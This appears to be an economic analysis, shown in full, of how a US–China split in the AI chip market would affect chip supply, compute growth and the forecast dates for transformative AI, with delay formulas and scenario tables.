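At the low value of λ, most of the loss comes from the other side's worse chips and little from slower American progress. If the gap stays at a third, the world loses 37% of its computing power, and 23 percentage points of that loss would disappear if the other side caught up. At the high value, slower American progress causes most of the loss.

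These totals apply only once chip supply has caught up with demand. During the present shortage, a split adds Chinese output without reducing American output, so it can slightly raise the world total while leaving Chinese buyers with much less computing power.

The second industry also cannot supply anywhere near a 40% share today. China makes about 6% of the world's AI chips by value, so it would need nearly seven times that share to serve its whole bloc. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it cannot yet fill its orders at home. For the first several years of Two blocs, buyers in China's bloc would probably face a shortage, and the world total would be closer to the 60% that the American side supplies alone than to 73%.

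## Turning the chip estimates into compute growth

The calculation so far shows how much computing a dollar buys on each side of a split. The total computing each side gets also depends on how much buyers spend and how many chips factories can make.

### Spending, price-performance and a ceiling

Over any year,

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

as long as suppliers can make that many chips. An AI chip needs a processor, memory, packaging and a data centre with enough power, so the scarcest of the four sets a ceiling, and spare capacity in the others adds nothing.

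The largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these trends imply that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). If cost-effectiveness instead improves by 49% a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, compute grows about 2.5-fold. This matches Epoch AI's direct measurement that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may still be slowing, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

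The equation also holds during a shortage, but it is less useful for identifying causes. If suppliers cannot make more chips, extra spending only raises prices, and measured price-performance falls by the same factor. Compute then grows only as fast as factories expand and fit more computing power onto each wafer.

### Sales, installed compute and training runs

Installed compute is the total computing power of all AI chips sold and still working. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It grew faster than recent sales because the 2023 surge started from a small base. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, installed compute will eventually grow at about that rate. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of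 perhaps 16 million H100s was working.

Training compute for the largest language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year. This is possible because

training compute = installed world compute × developer's share × share used for the run × length of the run

and developers have been raising the other three factors. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold.

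OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If the top two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Until then, a leading developer can make up for a slightly smaller world supply by taking a larger share of it, but afterwards its compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

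### What happens to a lost buyer's chips

Suppose factories can make 100 chips, Chinese buyers would take 10 of them, and everyone else wants more than 100. If the Chinese market closes, the other buyers get 100 chips instead of 90, or 11% more, and the world total stays the same.

Memory makers went through something similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US export controls then closed that market. By the second half of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using nearly all of the world's supply. The controls explain only part of this change, because these companies' demand was already rising fast, and stockpiling probably inflated the December figure. Still, memory makers soon found other buyers.

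American licensing policy also treats chip capacity as shared. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a company exporting H200s to China must show that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers. That is hard to show in a shortage, since every H200 uses memory and packaging that could be used for another chip.

However, reallocation takes time. The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have about as much raw computing power as 600,000 H100s, or 3% of everything sold by the end of 2025. While they sit there, less computing power is in use worldwide. Chips designed for China are also harder to sell elsewhere, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 showed.

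### Which limits bind in late 2026

The scarcest input to AI chip production has changed about once a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was advanced packaging, until TSMC expanded its lines. Memory came next, and Epoch AI expects it to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

Advanced processors limited growth less, because AI chip designers used little of the supply and could outbid phone makers for more. That is changing as Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers in March. The Chinese commentary *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that those lines were running above nominal capacity and that customers had booked all of TSMC's 2-nanometre output until 2028. It also reports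 SK Hynix's view that the memory shortage could last until 2030, partly because a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

The same commentary names electricity for data centres as the main limit in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI points to packaging and memory. Both can be right, because some cloud companies may lack the power connections to use more chips while others have spare power and are waiting for chips.

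TSMC is expanding quickly. In January 2026 it planned to invest up to $56 billion during the year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which covers the company's call with investors, reports that by October the plan was $60 billion to $64 billion. The second factory in Arizona should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the call that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not say whether it would widen or narrow because customers keep raising their orders, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

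### Signs that demand has become the limit

Rental prices are the quickest signal of whether chip supply is catching up with demand. Hourly rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Chiam and colleagues found that they were rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Rents on old chips normally fall as better chips arrive. If new chips offer 35% more computing per dollar each year, rents on old ones should fall by about a quarter a year. A return to such declines would suggest that supply was catching up.

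Unsold stock at Nvidia, idle memory lines, cuts to TSMC's investment plans, or a drop in Nvidia's gross margin from its present 75% would be stronger evidence that demand was limiting chip production. The most direct sign would be chips that a seller had meant for China and could not sell elsewhere at a similar price. Once that happened, a closed market would reduce the number of chips made.

Usage figures are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. If both rates continued, demand would soon exceed any plausible supply. But the estimated ranges for the end of 2025 overlap. Installed chips could produce 0.5 to 20 billion output tokens a second, and demand was 0.2 to 4 billion, so the estimates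 don't establish that demand exceeded supply at that time. Higher prices would also slow demand growth.

### How long each effect takes

Limits on chips take effect soonest. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. Developing a model on the new chips takes perhaps another 6 to 18 months. A developer that loses access to chips therefore has weaker models within a year or two than it otherwise would.

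Limits on chipmaking tools take several years to have an effect. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and the damage to its advanced chipmaking was clear by about 2023. A tool limit that begins now would probably start to hold back Chinese chip output around 2030 and Chinese AI models a year or two after that. Limits on memory and design software take effect sooner than limits on tools but later than limits on chips themselves.

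Lost research is the main way a split hurts buyers on the American side, and its effects take the longest to appear. During a shortage, these buyers first get more chips because Chinese buyers get fewer. Years later, they get chips that are slightly worse than they would have been.

### Will spending growth run out?

AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP. If it grows 70% a year, it will reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of today's world output. It already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that spend the most. Developers can use a growing share of the world's chips for a few years, but Epoch AI calculates that once that share can't rise further, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year.

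Some forecasters therefore expect compute growth to slow sharply between 2028 and 2030. If spending then grows 10% a year and price-performance 35%, compute grows about 1.5-fold a year. The compute of the largest AI systems has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, so a given increase would take three times as long. An estimate based on chip production gives a similar rate if output grows 30% a year and performance per chip 20%.

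Rapid revenue growth is the main reason to doubt this. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and companies that earn money this fast can keep buying chips. But total spending could keep doubling from a trillion dollars only if AI sped up the whole economy. That may happen, but it would be close to transformative AI, so forecasters can't simply assume it when estimating when transformative AI will arrive.

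Compute would also keep growing if spending slowed. Suppose yearly sales of compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then stays flat while price-performance rises 35% a year. Installed compute still grows 81% in the first year, 60% in the second and 51% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Developers could also get more for their money if competition cut Nvidia's margin. Halving the price of chips would be worth about 2.3 years of price-performance progress at 35% a year, though it could happen only once.

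Market size would matter more if spending growth slowed. Factories would catch up with demand, so losing a buyer would reduce output. Price-performance would also account for most of the remaining compute growth. At today's growth rates of 70% a year for spending and 35% for price-performance, price-performance contributes 36% of compute growth, measured in logarithms. If spending grew only 10% a year, it would contribute 76%. In the pessimistic case, the Wider split cuts the yearly gain in price-performance from 35% to 25.6%. That would remove 9% of compute growth at today's spending growth and 18% after the slowdown.

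### The scenarios in one table

The table compares the compute bought in a year with what the same buyers would have bought without a split. Each entry gives a middle estimate, with a range in brackets. The frontier bloc is everyone on the American side. In Two blocs, "China" includes the countries that join it.

| Scenario | Whose compute | While chips are sold out | Ten years on, with supply caught up |
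|---|---|---|---|
| Present split | Frontier bloc | +11% (+5% to +16%) | −2% (0% to −16%) |
| | China | −65% (−42% to −78%) | −67% (0% to −92%) |
| | World | 0% (0% to +3%) | −8% (0% to −24%) |
| Wider split | Frontier bloc | +11% (+5% to +16%) | −5% (−1% to −35%) |
| | China | −65% (−42% to −78%) | −68% (−1% to −94%) |
| | World | 0% (0% to +3%) | −12% (−1% to −41%) |
| Two blocs | Frontier bloc | +67% at most | −23% (−3% to −51%) |
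| | China | −88% (−85% to −91%) | −74% (−3% to −95%) |
| | World | 0% (0% to +3%) | −43% (−3% to −69%) |

The sold-out column needs only two inputs. The first is the share of American AI chips that Chinese buyers would take without a split, which is 10% (range 5% to 14%), or 40% in Two blocs. The second is the computing power that Chinese makers produce, which equals 4% to 7% of Nvidia's. The lower figure covers only Huawei in 2026, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at just under 4%. The higher figure adds the other Chinese makers in proportion to their unit sales. If half of Chinese output exists only because of the split, the split raises the world total by up to 3%.

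The Present split and the Wider split look the same in that column because they remove the same AI chips from China. The 67% in Two blocs is an upper limit, since the frontier bloc would need data centres and power for all those extra chips. It is also too high for AI chips in particular. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If every other country had joined China's side, that side would have had 28% of the compute, not 40%.

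The ten-year column carries over the earlier steps:

| Input | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in research, Present split | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Cut in research, Wider split | 5% | 7% | 24% |
| Cut in research, Two blocs | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Returns to research (λ) | 0.14 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chip price rise from lost learning | under 1% | 0.2% to 2% | counted under research |
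| Chinese computing per dollar, compared with the American side's | equal | one third | one tenth |

In the Present split, the middle cut is 2% because chip designers, who would cut their research by 7%, supply about 30% of the gain in performance. In the Wider split, the middle cut is the net cut after other firms outside China take over most of the lost sales. Chips reflect research done four years earlier. Without a split, price-performance would rise 35% a year. Chinese buyers account for 10% of AI chip spending in the Present and Wider splits and 40% in Two blocs. Neither side changes its budget.

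The frontier bloc's figures depend mostly on λ, while China's depend almost entirely on how good Chinese chips become. The world's loss in the Present split comes mainly from Chinese buyers getting less for their money. Forecasts of the most capable AI system should use the frontier row, because the world row would overstate the delay about fourfold.

With the middle inputs, once spending grows only 10% a year, the frontier bloc's compute would grow 49% a year without a split, 48% in the Present split, 47% in the Wider split and 43% in Two blocs. With the unfavourable inputs, the rates for the three splits would be 44%, 38% and 32%.

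### Counting one cost fall twice

The learning curve and the research equation can describe the same improvement. Suppose a forecaster working on Two blocs takes the 20% rise in unit cost from the learning curve and a 19% loss of performance from lower research spending, and assumes that sellers pass on the full cost. Multiplying them gives

0.81 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.68

or 32% less computing per dollar. But the 20% already includes some of the research effect, so the real loss lies between 19% and 32%. To limit the overlap, the ten-year column counts about half of the learning effect in the middle case and none of it in the unfavourable case, where the research effect is at its largest.

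### Lost buyers and lost factories

A war over Taiwan would also split the chip market, and people sometimes cite its cost as the cost of decoupling. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over the island would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Much of the damage would come from losing access to advanced processors, most of which are made in Taiwan.

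If AI chip makers lose some buyers during a shortage, the factories keep running and other customers take the chips, but losing factories reduces the total supply. Suppose yearly sales of compute have been growing 2.5-fold and the latest year added 100 units, so installed compute is about 167. The next year would normally add 250, for a total of 417. If a war removed 90% of new chips, roughly TSMC's share of advanced production, the year would add only 25 units. Installed compute would then be 192, which is 54% less than it would have been without the war. The true loss would be somewhat smaller, since TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

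Replacing the factories would take years, even with unlimited money, because many of the engineers who know how to run them live in Taiwan. TSMC plans 13 more advanced factories there over the next few years and only five or six elsewhere. Epoch AI has modelled a Taiwan shock and decoupling, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. A forecast that includes a war should give it a separate probability and model it as a cut in supply. The share of lost buyers should represent only the political split.

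## Turning slower compute growth into later AI dates

In the middle estimate, ten years of the Wider split leave buyers on the American side with about 5% less computing power than they would otherwise have had. This would delay developers by about a week if their effective compute were still growing many-fold each year, and by a month or more if progress had slowed sharply by then.

### How timeline models use compute

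Early forecasters compared computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec used the number of operations the brain performs per second to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the source of the usual effective-compute method, estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050.

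Tom Davidson's takeoff model sets the requirement in a similar way, but lets AI do part of the research. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Having less compute therefore delays progress further, because AI also does less of the research. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave a date of 2040. Compute has since grown, and algorithms have improved, faster than Davidson expected. Updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

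*GATE* has one module that converts any path of dollar investment into effective compute, allowing for frictions and limits on scaling, and another that converts effective compute into automated tasks. The first module also works separately, so a forecaster can use it to study slower chip progress without accepting GATE's assumptions about the wider economy. With its median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034.

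The AI Futures Model of December 2025 comes from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Its reference point is a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rather than the brain. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The modellers guess what horizon would let an AI replace a company's whole coding staff, and extend METR's trend to that point. They then adjust the trend for slower compute growth, for AI's help with research and for the chance that later doublings of the horizon come more easily. With median settings, the model forecasts full automation of coding in 2032. Software accounts for most of the progress in most of its simulations, so a split that slows only hardware matters less than in Cotra's model.

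### The delay formula

Suppose that effective compute grows at a continuous yearly rate G, and that AI would reach the stated ability T years from now. Effective compute then still has to grow by G × T, measured in logarithms. If a split lowers the growth of price-performance by δ, developers cover the same distance more slowly:

(G − δ) × (T + delay) = G × T

delay = δ × T ÷ (G − δ)

A one-off rise in the price of computing, k, leaves the growth rate alone and sets developers back by a fixed amount:

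delay = ln(1 + k) ÷ G

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes and that horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Lengthening the doubling time by 10% would delay it by about six months, whereas a one-off loss of 10% of the horizon would delay it by only 33 days.

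For a split, G can come from measured trends. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, and an estimate discussed below puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold. Together they give

G = ln(5) + ln(3.5) ≈ 2.86

The date used here is mid-2032 (T = 5.5). Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures modellers, adjusted the model's output using his judgement and expects full automation of coding then.

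In the Wider split, the full 24% cut in research lowers price-performance growth by 0.011 if λ, the returns to research, is 0.14, and by 0.072 if λ is 1. The formula gives delays of eight days and seven weeks, respectively.

Even these delays are overestimates, because chips sold in 2032 will mostly reflect research that companies did by 2028. With a four-year lag, the split slows chip progress only in the last year and a half, so T − 4 replaces T in the numerator and the delays shrink to two days and two weeks.

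One-off effects have no such lag, but they are small. In Two blocs, lost learning could raise the price of a chip by up to 4%, which would delay the date by five days. Conversely, while chips are sold out, closing the Chinese market leaves American-side buyers with about 11% more computing power, a one-off gain that brings the date forward by about two weeks.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

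*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies a much larger slowdown than a split would cause. It starts from the observation that, from 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled roughly every seven months and the compute developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

They also assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithms improve in response to the compute developers spend on experiments. Given steady growth in both series, these assumptions imply that the horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

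To check part of this, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after correcting for larger models that had not been trained on proportionally more data.

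Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. In the delay formula, a larger T likewise means a longer delay. Extra compute also seemed to bring smaller gains at the top of the range. Allowing for this raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

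Slower chip progress from a split would delay these dates far less than slower growth in spending would. The worst case for the Wider split lowers compute growth of 1.61 by 0.072, or 4.5%. Under the proportional rule, that would lengthen a seven-month doubling time by about ten days.

The proportional rule is open to doubt. As with the learning curve, we cannot tell which series drives the other when both grow steadily. The Llama and Qwen comparison shows that more training compute lengthens horizons when algorithms stay fixed. But the proportional rule also requires that compute used for experiments drives algorithmic progress, which the comparison does not test.

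Recent evidence also weakens the first observation. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, reports that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, although compute costs grew no faster than before. It estimates that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, gave developers about two years of ordinary progress at little extra cost. The rule also assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. It would fail if AI researchers could keep improving AI without more chips.

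### When less compute also slows algorithms

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. A cut in computing power can therefore slow both parts of effective compute.

How much slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress depends on whether people or chips limit the research. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which a 1% rise in the growth of research inputs eventually raises algorithmic growth by about 0.95%. If experiment compute is the only input, algorithmic growth falls almost in proportion to compute growth. If researchers contribute two-thirds of the input and their number keeps growing, a 1% fall in compute growth lowers algorithmic growth by only about 0.31%.

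Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a developer that loses 10% of its research compute but keeps its staff makes software progress about 4.6% more slowly at first. The slowdown would be smaller if the developer protected its experiments by cutting back on something else.

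Some algorithmic techniques help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of such techniques. If so, smaller runs would also get less from the algorithms that developers already have.

The loss from this second effect is probably slight. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. After ten years of Two blocs, the middle estimate is that the American side has 23% less compute. If the technique's benefit rises smoothly between 10^20 and 10^25 operations, a run with 23% less compute would lose about 3% of that benefit.

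When algorithms slow in full proportion to compute, the delay formula becomes simpler. Let g be the growth of compute alone. Both parts of effective compute shrink by the same percentage, so algorithms cancel out:

delay = δ × (T − 4) ÷ (g − δ)

With compute growing fivefold a year, g is 1.61. Using it instead of G = 2.86 nearly doubles the delays. The results below use this cautious choice.

### Delays in the three scenarios

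Two cases cover most of the range. In the fast case, compute keeps growing fivefold a year and AI reaches the stated ability in mid-2032. In the slow case, AI reaches it in 2047, the earlier of two medians from a 2023 survey of AI academics. By then, spending grows only 10% a year and price-performance 35%, so compute grows 1.49-fold a year. Algorithmic progress slows along with it, from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.36-fold.

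The slow case does not require growth to slow immediately. With the four-year lag, only growth after 2030 enters the formula.

Each entry gives the middle estimate of the delay for American developers, with the favourable and unfavourable cases in brackets. The research cuts and values of λ are those used for the compute table.

| Scenario | AI otherwise arrives in mid-2032, fast growth | AI otherwise arrives in 2047, slow growth |
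|---|---|---|
| Present split | 1 day (0 to 10 days) | 1 month (1 week to 1.3 years) |
| Wider split | 3 days (1 day to 4 weeks) | 4 months (1 month to 3.6 years) |
| Two blocs | 2 weeks (2 days to 6 weeks) | 1.8 years (2 months to 7 years) |

Lost learning would add less than a month in any row. The unfavourable figures for 2047 are somewhat too high, because an industry that has advanced more slowly has easier improvements left to find. In the fast case, the extra chips that American developers receive during the shortage would bring the date forward by two to three weeks if the shortage lasted. That gain is larger than the middle delay in the Present and Wider splits, so AI could well arrive slightly earlier on net.

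The expected date affects the delay more than anything else. Between the two columns, the middle delay for the Wider split grows about 44-fold, roughly a factor of eleven because the split has longer to affect chips and a factor of four because growth elsewhere is slower. The returns to research, λ, matter next most. In the slow case, raising λ from 0.14 to 1 while holding the research cut at 7% lengthens the delay from six weeks to eleven months. Raising the cut from 5% to 24% at a λ of 0.4 lengthens it from three months to sixteen.

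Recent revenue growth favours the fast case for the next few years. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of eightfold when he wrote. Developers spend much of that revenue on compute. But the slow case becomes more likely once the top developers can no longer raise their share of the world's AI chips.

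### Whose date moves

American developers lead Chinese ones and have far more computing power, so the first developer to reach the goal would very probably be American. The table above therefore also applies to the claim that "decoupling will delay AI", if that claim is about when anyone first builds it.

Chinese developers face a different calculation. In the middle estimates they lose about two-thirds of their computing power in the Present and Wider splits, and more in Two blocs. The one-off formula gives these delays:

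| Scenario | AI otherwise arrives in mid-2032, fast growth | AI otherwise arrives in 2047, slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Present and Wider splits | 4 to 8 months | 1.6 to 2.9 years |
| Two blocs | 9 to 16 months | 1.9 to 3.4 years |

The lower figures assume that Chinese algorithms advance as fast as they would have without the split, perhaps by copying published work. The upper figures assume that algorithms fall behind in proportion to compute. For 2047, the quality of Chinese chips matters more than either assumption. The delay would nearly disappear if Chinese chips matched American ones, and it could exceed six years if they offered a tenth as much computing per dollar.

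These delays add to an existing gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If algorithms were equal and compute grew fivefold a year, a tenfold gap would put the developer with less compute about 17 months behind. Chinese companies have narrowed such gaps by training on the outputs of stronger models and hiring well, and a split would not necessarily stop either practice.

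A claim about delay should name the developer, the ability and the date expected without a split. For example, if AI would otherwise automate coding in mid-2032, the Wider split would delay American developers by about three days, or four weeks at worst, before counting any extra chips they receive. It would delay Chinese developers by four to eight months, so an average of the two delays would be wrong for both groups.

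### Does compute still set the date?

All of this assumes that AI improves because effective compute grows, and that computing power accounts for much of that growth. Evidence from late 2026 supports a larger role for algorithms than in the older models.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see figures that outsiders can only estimate. He says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The fivefold trend relies on public estimates, so it may overstate how fast compute has grown.

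Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If most of the progress comes from algorithms but developers need chips to find them, the more cautious version of the delay formula applies. A split has little effect only if researchers would have found the same algorithms with fewer chips.

Benchmarks also show faster progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Progress sped up around April 2024, about when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

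METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

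Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company also has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below half. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns training compute, and it gives chips back much of their importance. If Tadepalli is right, a developer short of chips would gain less from AI researchers.

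The blogger nostalgebraist, in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI-assisted research caused the speed-up. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both changes if it reached Anthropic later. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading, though METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. The late arrival of reinforcement learning would bring one jump, while AI-assisted research could keep speeding up progress.

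A faster pace of AI progress, from either cause, shortens the delay that a market split produces. If AI progress permanently doubled in speed, an ability that forecasters had expected in mid-2032 at the old pace would arrive in under three years. If a split beginning now led companies to cut research, those cuts would not yet have affected any chip on sale by then. Some forecasts give even earlier dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If such dates are right, a split would matter only by changing who gets the chips that already exist or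 are about to leave the factory.

A long delay requires the opposite conditions, in which AI stalls for some years, spending slows, and algorithms depend on compute. Someone who expects a split to delay AI by years should therefore state that they are also predicting a late date for AI.

### The delay beside ordinary forecast error

Revisions to the timeline models have been much larger than most of these delays. Updating the data in Davidson's model moved its date around ten years earlier. The AI Futures team's earlier model gave 2027 to 2028 for an AI that codes better than the best people, and its December 2025 model gives 2032 for full automation of coding. The team estimates the difference at roughly three to five years, mostly because the new model better represents how AI speeds up research. Moravec's revision was 30 years.

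The wording of a survey question can shift forecast dates even more. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, a gap of 69 years.

Forecasts one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI compared a survey's predictions for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. For the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. The larger errors were all underestimates of AI progress.

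The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Nobody could detect a delay of three days, or even four months, by watching when AI arrives. An estimate of the delay can still be useful because it compares two futures that share the same unknowns. If a forecaster misjudges how much compute transformative AI requires, both predicted dates shift, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them.

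The most careful way to account for a split is to shift each date in a forecast separately. Lifland gives a 10% chance that AI automates coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. With the middle inputs, the Wider split doesn't change the 2027 date and delays the 2032 date by three days. It delays the 2085 date by about 14 months if growth has slowed by then and chips can still improve by 35% a year, which physical limits make doubtful.
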